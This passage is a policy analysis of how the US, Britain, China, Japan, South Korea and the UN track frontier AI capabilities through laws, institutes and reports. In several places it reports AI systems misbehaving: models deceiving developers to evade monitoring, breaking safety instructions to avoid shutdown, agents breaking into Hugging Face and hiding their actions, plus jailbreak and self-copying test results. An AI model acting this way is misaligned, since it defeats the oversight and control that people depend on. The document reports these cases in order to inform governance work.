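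The report is due 90 days after the president submits the year's budget. Congress knows when that happens, so it would know when the report was late. The committees would also receive the report while Congress was considering what to spend, which might encourage them to read the part about staff shortages. But presidents often submit budgets late, and each delay would postpone the report too.

The bill also defines a frontier system in a sensible way. The centre's director would have 180 days to publish a definition based on capabilities and could then update it whenever appropriate. This avoids fixing a compute threshold in law, but the director, like the European Commission, could decide for years that no update was needed.

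Other clauses would limit how the centre's knowledge could be used. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, so CAISSI could lawfully continue not publishing them. The centre would have no power to regulate. Information that a company gave it could not be made public without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer gave the centre evidence that its model could escape, a regulator would have to get that evidence from another source before acting on it.

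There is a reasonable case for this protection, since companies would take part voluntarily and would share less if a worrying result might lead to a fine. But the clause seems broader than it needs to be, because Congress could stop regulators from punishing a company for information it volunteered and still let them use that information to prevent an accident.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISSI's present budget, and the whole section would expire after five years. It would also let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries no higher than the Vice President's, which is high for a civil servant but far below what leading AI companies pay. A June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In either case, Congress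 would decide on the actual spending separately.

### Two versions of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led both the June draft and the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House sent the July bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would create the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give its holder a long list of duties with deadlines.

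The Under Secretary would have to review the rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents. The Under Secretary would have to review every report and send Congress and the president a yearly summary, starting by 1 January 2028. Large developers would also provide summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models, usually every three months. Much of this closely follows SB 53, including the definition of an incident. Both definitions include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

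The Under Secretary would also have to review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years and publish a decision with reasons each time. This is a better duty than the EU's, which sets no fixed interval for reconsidering its threshold. However, the bill would allow the Under Secretary only to raise the number. Since developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, it would often be more useful to lower it. An Under Secretary who found that dangerous models fell below the threshold could say so in the published decision but could not lower the threshold to cover them. The sponsors presumably wanted to reassure smaller companies that the law would not spread to them, but the bill's revenue and spending limits already protect those companies from most of its duties.

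The July bill would leave the regular assessment of the largest developers to private bodies called independent verification organisations. Each of these developers would have to hire one, which would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. An organisation applying for a licence would have to explain how its methods would keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. No other measure in this section attaches such a direct consequence to failing to keep up.

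Under this arrangement, the government would still rely on organisations that the developers pay. The bill contains rules against conflicts of interest, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a yearly report to Congress by its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, on whether the organisations remain independent of the industry. But to know when a verifier's methods are obsolete, the Under Secretary would need staff who understand current methods at least as well as the verifier does. The bill wouldn't require those staff to test models themselves, though testing models is the most obvious way to gain that knowledge.

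If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Congress would receive every order and, every six months, a report on how the Secretary had used the power.

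In return, the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. State attorneys general could have chosen to receive the federal reports, but legislatures would have lost much of their ability to ask for different information if those reports were inadequate.

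The revised version drops this restriction. Trahan has continued without Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would still create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models and would still rely on independent verification. They call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills now under discussion because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

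### Approval before release, and inspectors inside companies

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a model is released. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. To approve or refuse each model, a regulator would have to judge what the model can do, so licensing would bring a duty to track capabilities. It would also give developers a decision they could challenge, which they don't have when the government privately asks them to delay a release.

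Approval before release is a limited way of keeping up with AI, because it comes after the developer has trained the model and perhaps used it internally for months. The models behind some of the 2026 incidents were still in testing. Under the MONITOR Act, independent organisations would also do the assessments, so officials could end up approving models based largely on those organisations' reports.

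The SAFE AI Act would go further on both points. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISSI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew and to keep meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let CAISSI ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on growth, officials would have to measure capabilities repeatedly rather than once before release.

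Placing evaluators inside several companies would be a very large job for CAISSI as it was in late 2026, with $10 million a year and no permanent director. The evaluators would need to understand each company's systems well enough to notice what its staff had missed, and the companies compete fiercely for people with those skills. If Congress gave CAISSI the new powers without many more staff, inspectors could end up approving tests that the companies had designed and run.

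The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current bills with a formal Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its three sponsors give their reasons for it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs says it would adapt as the technology changes, while Maloy emphasises clear rules, an outside check on companies' work, and room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text when they published the outline on 19 November.

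Little time is left in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would begin almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Even if the new Congress passed it and the president signed it in January, government evaluators might not have to begin their regular work inside the companies until July 2028.

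## What do Britain, China, Japan and South Korea ask of their authorities?

Britain has built an AI testing centre without a statute, and it is much larger than the American one, which Congress is debating whether to write into law. Japan and South Korea have passed laws on tracking AI but given the work to much smaller institutes. China's Cybersecurity Law has included a sentence on monitoring AI risk since January 2026, but Chinese officials learn more from older rules that make companies submit chatbots for checks before launch.

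### Britain's institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. According to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, its mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". In effect, this is a duty to track AI advances, but it has no legal force. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

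The AI Security Institute has grown quickly. Its *Fourth progress report* counted just over 30 people on the technical team in spring 2024. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Its budget is about eight times CAISSI's, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the Institute's testing, research and work on technical standards.

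No statute sets the Institute's tasks, so ministers could change its priorities, or close it, without a vote in Parliament. They have shown little interest in putting it into law. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the Institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). When another MP asked in May 2026 whether voluntary commitments through the Institute were enough, the minister responding began with the same argument about oversight at the point of use, then cited new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief).

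Regulation at the point of use works for a hospital's diagnostic tool because a health regulator can examine how doctors use it. But regulators can't use this approach to find out what a frontier model can do before it has users. The government created the Institute to do that.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish a report on AI developers' use of copyright works within nine months. That duty applied only once, and Parliament has passed nothing similar on dangerous capabilities.

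### What the Trends Report measured

Britain's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years. Until December 2025 it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, as its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains. It then published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which compares models over time in several areas.

For example, the Institute tested models on hacking tasks, which it graded by the experience a person would need to complete them. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks on average, and by late 2025 they completed about half. In 2025 the Institute tested the first model that could complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would take, was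 doubling about every eight months.

Progress outside hacking was similar. Models completed over 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023. In biology and chemistry, the best models were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests took place in controlled conditions, so a model would not necessarily succeed 60% of the time on the open internet.

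The Institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, using methods that worked across many kinds of harmful request. But finding such methods was getting harder. It took them about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The extra effort would stop a casual user, though probably not a determined group.

The report also covers AI's effects on ordinary users. A third of people surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

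The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls the Trends Report a "clear, authoritative picture" of what frontier systems can and can't do. That is too strong about what they can't do, because testers can miss abilities. Still, the report is close to the yearly account of capabilities that the AI Security and Innovation Act would require from the US Secretary of Commerce. Britain produced it without a law, but has no date for the next one.

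A date would matter because the figures go out of date quickly. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Institute had found that the length of hacking tasks had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend. Doubling every eight months, as estimated in December, multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year (2^(12/8)), while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3 (2^(12/5)). The comparison is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same tasks and models. But a minister who relied on the December figure in the summer would have expected much slower progress.

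### Access by negotiation

The Institute can test unreleased models only if their developers let it. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. Access was retained, and the Institute was soon evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models.

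That is a success, but "retain" suggests that the government thought it might lose the access, and it also had to involve the US government. Even with three years of expertise and a large budget, a British agency still depended on foreign companies and, apparently, on US goodwill.

The lack of legal power also shows when something goes wrong. In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan appeals to developers to "not release the system" if they cannot adequately control the risks. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, lists ten gaps in British AI policy. They include the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, of statutory access to models and of mandatory incident reporting.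 The committee praises the Institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Testing can create risks of its own. In the summer of 2026, the Institute was one of the organisations whose AI agents did things their operators had not intended. Its test environment had internet access by design. After detecting the incident, the Institute stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. Narayan told MPs that it was now limiting internet access more tightly and monitoring evaluations in real time. If a legislature makes an agency test dangerous models, the agency will need secure facilities as well as access to the models.

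British officials also learn about AI by using it. In two pilot programmes, government cyber specialists used frontier models to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of code from 18 departments. The government could therefore see how much the models help on its own old and untidy software, which laboratory scores don't measure.

### Would a bill change the Institute's position?

Britain's most likely route to new powers is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water supply. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

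Smith's opinion article in UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), gives a fuller and more hostile account. Smith writes that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith complains that ministers introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

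Smith's complaint about timing is a good one, but there is weaker evidence for Smith's other argument, that regulation will slow British access to frontier models. Smith cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, against 11% in the EU. But Britain had no law on frontier AI when these delays happened, so the 7% must have other causes. The four-point difference might be better evidence of the AI Act's effect, although other EU rules could also put developers off.

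Neither Smith nor Telecompaper describes a change in the Institute's status. The clause would give the government optional powers, with the Institute presumably supplying expertise, but would not require anyone to test the next model or report the results to Parliament.

A second bill is even less likely to help. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. Such private members' bills very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government will not back this one, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it is considering narrower measures on national security risks.

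### China: a duty of the state and a test for chatbots

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 on AI mostly concerns support for research, training data and computing infrastructure, but it also commits the state to strengthening safety supervision and "risk monitoring and assessment".

Article 20 gives the duty to "the state" without naming a ministry. It does not say how often the state must carry out the duty or who must receive the results, and it sets no penalty for failing to do so. Chinese statutes often contain general provisions like this, which ministries can later use as a basis for more detailed rules. In the meantime, orders from the Communist Party may have more effect on officials. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China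 should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response in AI.

The AI Safety Governance Framework shows more clearly what officials intend to monitor. A national standards committee published the first version in September 2024. China's computer emergency response centre led work on the second, which followed a year later under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. It covers misuse and the loss of human control over AI, and suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The framework isn't binding, but it was revised after only a year. The EU's rules leave similar updates to the compute threshold to the Commission's judgement.

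China's binding tests come from rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Before offering the Chinese public a service able to influence opinion, a company must assess the service's safety and register it with the authorities. A technical standard for the assessment requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It also requires at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions, a limit meant to discourage excessive caution. Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration check the service before the company can register it.

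Hundreds of services have been through this process, so Chinese officials see a public chatbot before its users do. Britain's institute has no right to see models before release. But the Chinese review mostly covers what a model says, including whether it contradicts official political values, and much less what it can do. A model could refuse every forbidden question and still be highly capable of hacking. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, including the internal systems that worry Western regulators.

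Research bodies such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works under the industry ministry, do more of the testing for dangerous abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory found no self-copying in the models that Fudan University had judged dangerous. Several such institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Article 20 doesn't assign the testing of frontier models to any of them, so how much they test depends on their own plans and on ministries' requests.

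China has a much stricter duty to report incidents once they have happened. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within an hour. If the incident is major, the authority responsible for that infrastructure then has half an hour to inform the national internet regulator and police. These deadlines are much shorter than any in the EU or American laws on AI. The rules would cover an AI agent breaking into a power company's network, but not a worrying result inside a laboratory.

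The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These standards could cover training and internal use, which the chatbot rules do not cover. The timing is uncertain, because the State Council, China's cabinet, had already put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024.

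### Japan: a duty to investigate

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, contains the clearest duty to track AI in any of the four countries. Under Article 16, the state is to collect information on trends in AI research and use in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which improper uses of AI have infringed people's rights, and consider how to respond. It then uses its findings to guide, advise and inform developers, businesses and others.

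The Japanese clause ends in *mono to suru*, which means roughly "is to" and which Japanese lawyers generally consider softer than the usual form for "must". The Act uses the firmer form to require businesses that use AI to cooperate with the government's measures. It has no fines for those that refuse, so in practice the government depends on persuasion and publicity.

Article 16 is also better suited to harms that have already happened than to new dangers. It specifically requires officials to analyse cases in which someone's rights have been harmed. A model that could help make a weapon, but hasn't yet, falls only under the general duty to follow trends. The article describes all this work as research that helps to promote AI, and promoting AI was the Act's main purpose.

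Japan's national AI plan is drawn up by an AI strategy headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, and all ministers are members. The cabinet approved the first plan in December 2025. A month later, the Cabinet Office questioned the company X about its chatbot Grok, which users had asked to make sexualised images of real people. This was the kind of case that Article 16 describes, but officials could have learned of it without the law because the images were already in the news around the world.

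Japan's AI Safety Institute is responsible for the tests. The government set it up in February 2024 inside an agency for information technology, and the Act doesn't mention it. The institute had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government said it wanted to double that number soon and eventually match the size of the British institute.

### South Korea: a plan every three years

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It is the only one of the four countries' laws that both gives the task to a specific official and says how often they must do it. The science minister must draw up a national AI plan every three years, and a national committee chaired by the president has to approve it. The minister must also compile and publish surveys, statistics and indicators on AI.

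These duties require more planning and counting than testing. A minister could meet them with figures on investment, patents and jobs, and say little about what the newest models can do. Three years is also a long time between Korean plans. Britain's institute measured that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubled every five months. If that pace continued, the tasks would become more than a hundred times longer from one plan to the next.

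The clause on the safety institute is weaker. The minister "may operate" an AI safety research institute to protect people from the risks of AI, with tasks that include analysing risks and developing evaluation methods. The institute opened in November 2024, more than a year before the Act took effect, inside a state research centre for electronics, with plans for about 30 staff. The Act gives it a legal basis but does not require the minister to operate it, so a future minister could lawfully close it.

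South Korea already has one thing that Britain's committee wants, a legal duty on developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks over a model's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the minister. If the minister suspects a breach, officials can demand documents and inspect the company. The decree that implements the Act limits this duty to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California, and adds conditions about how advanced the model is and how far it affects people's lives and rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met the test, so no developer yet had to send safety reports.

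The sanctions are mild too. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. A large foreign developer would probably care more about its reputation in Korea than about the fine.

### Is money worth more than a statute?

The British example suggests that a well-funded body without a statutory duty can do more than a poorly funded one with it. Japan's duty to investigate and South Korea's clause on its institute are both stronger in law than anything in Britain. Yet the British institute has over three times as many technical specialists as either of the other two institutes had staff when it opened, and it has published two years of measurements that other governments can use. A legal duty alone doesn't give a body the staff to find flaws in a model's safeguards. Companies may also speak more openly to a body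 that can't fine them, which is probably part of why they gave the British institute access.

Narayan (2026) made a related point about the factory inspectorate of 1833 in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but Narayan said those laws "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

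The AI Security Institute has far more resources than the four factory inspectors had, but it lacks their two legal protections, so the history helps the government less than it seems to. The Factory Act of 1833 gave the inspectors the right to enter any mill and required them to report to a minister twice a year, which meant that no minister could tell them to stop writing. Partly because of these protections, inspectors with little money produced some of the best evidence on working conditions in Victorian Britain.

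CAISSI is a weak test of the argument because it has neither a statute nor much money, but it does show how easily a body with no legal duty to publish can stop publishing. If Britain's next government lost interest in AI safety, or a large developer stopped cooperating, the Institute's budget would not help it much. Money seems to matter more for how much a government learns this year, while a statute matters more for whether it will still be learning, and reporting to Parliament, in five years. The case for a statute is stronger in Britain than it would be elsewhere because the Institute already has the expertise, and the law would only have to secure its access and its reports.

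The table applies the five questions from the start to the general duty to follow AI in each country.

| Question | Britain | China | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | AI Security Institute, by government mandate only | "The state" | The state | Science minister; the safety institute is optional |
| What does it cover? | Capabilities and risks of frontier models | AI risks, without further detail | Trends in AI research and use; cases of harm to people's rights | National plan, surveys and statistics |
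| How often? | No interval | No interval | No interval | Plan every three years |
| To whom? | Nobody named; in practice ministers, developers and sometimes the public | Nobody named | Developers, businesses and others, as guidance | National committee for the plan; the public for statistics |
| What if the body fails? | No legal consequence | No stated consequence | No stated consequence | No stated consequence for the minister |

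## What have international organisations been asked to do?

Most countries have nothing like Britain's AI Security Institute. In its preliminary report, the United Nations panel cites a UN trade agency's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. The panel adds that most advanced economies also lack the technical staff to follow rapid changes in the technology. For many governments, an international organisation may therefore be the only official source on what new models can do.

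International bodies have taken on this work since 2023. The UN has a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, a separate group of experts writes the International AI Safety Report, the OECD collects reports from companies, and national AI institutes run joint tests. Most of their output so far is compiled from what companies, researchers and national authorities have already chosen to publish.

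### The UN Panel's task

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body that spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI. According to Minkara (2026) of the UN's Washington office, the body concluded that governments needed a shared set of facts. UN members promised in September 2024 to create a scientific panel, and agreed its terms by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

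The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and none can be a UN employee. Each year the Panel must write a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments what the evidence shows but not what to do about it. The Panel can also publish thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary, and its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

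This duty is better than most of those in national law when judged by the five questions, because it specifies who must report, on what, how often and to whom. There is no penalty for a late report, but the Assembly may decide the future of both the Panel and the Dialogue at its session starting in September 2027, so the Panel could lose its mandate if its work is poor.

The Panel has much weaker powers than its duty requires. The resolution asks it to synthesise and analyse "existing research", but gives it no right to examine a model, question a company or see the results of a government's own tests. It requires disclosure only from the Panel's candidates and members, who must declare their conflicts of interest. The Panel's secretariat must rely on the UN's existing resources and on voluntary contributions, which for the first report came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network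 Fund.

The mandate also leaves out military AI. The Panel takes this to exclude the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military, so its work will not cover, for example, the risk that AI helps a hostile army develop a biological weapon.

### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Panel (2026) presented the report as groundwork for a first comprehensive report in 2027. The next annual report will inform the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

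The main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The length of certain software tasks that the best systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory experiments some have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

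The United Nations panel also reports that few organisations and countries build these systems. Companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had the other 10%.

The report discusses in some detail people who don't speak English. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a message about intravenous insecticides. The Panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic and whether the many existing rules and codes on AI have any effect.

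The report draws on 386 references, so a government with good advisers could have found nearly all of this elsewhere. Some of its most striking figures come from companies. Mozilla, for instance, reported that it fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 with help from advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel depends on such accounts, so it usually learns about a new model when the developer decides to write about it.

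The report differs from earlier surveys because of the Panel's membership. The members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and they reached broad consensus on the text, although none has to endorse every point. A minister who distrusts American or Chinese companies has less reason to distrust this group.

The work was done quickly and contains some small errors as a result. The reference list includes the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report twice, and a statistic on how many of today's jobs are new compares 2018 with 1945 in the summary but with 1940 in the main text. Governments will probably expect more careful checking in the full report.

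### Briefs between the yearly reports

If the software tasks that AI can complete keep doubling in length every four to seven months, they will be 3.3 to 8 times as long (2^(12/7) to 2^(12/4)) by the next yearly report. The Panel can respond sooner through its thematic briefs.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system, all of which were present in the Hugging Face incident: the system has a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that lets it do so.

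The Panel drew two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which a company can fix. The more serious one is that today's training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, better-secured test environments may not be enough for later models that understand the safeguards and can plan around them. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

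The brief shows what the Panel can do without new powers. It gave every government an assessment of the incident while the European Commission was still collecting answers from OpenAI. But the Panel had no right to OpenAI's records, so it had to rely on evidence that others had disclosed to examine why the agents behaved as they did.

The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* followed in November. It finds that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. It adds that they can use tests developed with native speakers to check how well AI systems perform in their own languages. Most governments could probably afford to do this.

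### How independent is the Panel?

The Panel's findings do not need UN approval, but scientists can come under pressure from other sources. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. According to the article's headline, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

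The resolution makes complaints about ties to donors hard to settle, because it requires members to keep their declarations of interest up to date but doesn't require the UN to publish them. Such a tie doesn't prove that a finding is wrong, and many leading AI researchers have had some connection with the industry. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain's representative asked the Panel to agree how it would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. That would help outsiders judge whether a member's interests could have affected the text.

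Governments also need to find the Panel's work useful. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists must be free from political influence to be credible. An institution loses its authority if it fails to balance these needs.

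### What came of the meeting in Geneva

The Panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The resolution describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation and share lessons. The Dialogue meets for no more than two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. It does not negotiate rules, and governments do not have to report to it on what they know or have done.

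Delegations from 163 countries took part in the dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers.

The UN Innovation Network's digest, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of emerging agreement identified by the co-chairs. Participants broadly agreed that AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity, that large gaps in computing power and skills persist, that human rights and children need protection, and that no single government or company can govern AI alone. None of these points commits a state to testing a model, reporting an incident or responding to the Panel's findings.

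One reason may be that the governments had other priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is understandable, since a country with few computers and few engineers has more urgent problems than whether the next frontier model will evade monitoring. But governments are the Panel's main audience, and they may be most interested in the parts of its work least related to frontier risk.

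Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among experts two weeks later. Several called the Geneva meeting a qualified success because it gave governments from the global South a real chance to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The resolution provides for the Dialogue to meet every year, though some of the experts thought it had a mandate for only one more meeting. The resolution sets venues only for 2026 and 2027, and the Assembly can reconsider after that.

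The 2027 meeting has a more ambitious task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. They could propose that states share test results or incident reports, but they are not required to.

### The American objection

The United States let the resolution pass by consensus in 2025 but demanded a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. Ukraine supported the Panel itself but objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

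The American representative cited sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said it should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

This objection is hard to defend as a description of the Panel, which cannot regulate anything, is not supposed to recommend policies, and has two American members. The objection is stronger as a prediction about where the process will lead. The 2027 co-chairs have to look for common ground between governments, and UN officials are already calling for rules. At the UN Secretary-General's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), which launched the preliminary report, Guterres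 concluded from the report that governments will have less say if AI advances "without shared rules". Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, said the risks were "too high", which is a judgement about how much risk people should accept as well as about the evidence. A government that opposes global rules on AI therefore has some reason to resist the process early.

Most of the states that replied have no leading AI companies. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of mainly developing countries, and asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain's representative argued that AI makes countries dependent on each other in a way that no state can govern alone. Iran wanted developing countries to have access to impartial scientific guidance, and Mexico regretted that anyone had called a vote. Many American allies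 also welcomed the Panel, including the EU's member states, Canada, Australia and South Korea.

These states have the better argument about knowledge, because they are exposed to AI systems that they cannot build or inspect, and they have no other official body where they can ask the scientists questions. The Panel's September brief strengthens their case. It points out that a failure in one organisation could spread across borders, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The United States puts peace and security first on its list of what the UN should do.

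Still, attending the meeting doesn't give these governments the information that American officials have. The NSA has a classified test of hacking ability, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements to test unreleased models. Uruguay has to rely on published research. Guterres said the Panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", Newsday reported, but that overstates what a public report can do.

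The United States has not withdrawn from the process altogether. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva, and the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which experts agreed that American engagement would improve the odds of progress in any international forum. The Panel's work mainly concerns American companies, so a lasting US boycott would make it even more dependent on published information.

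### The International AI Safety Report

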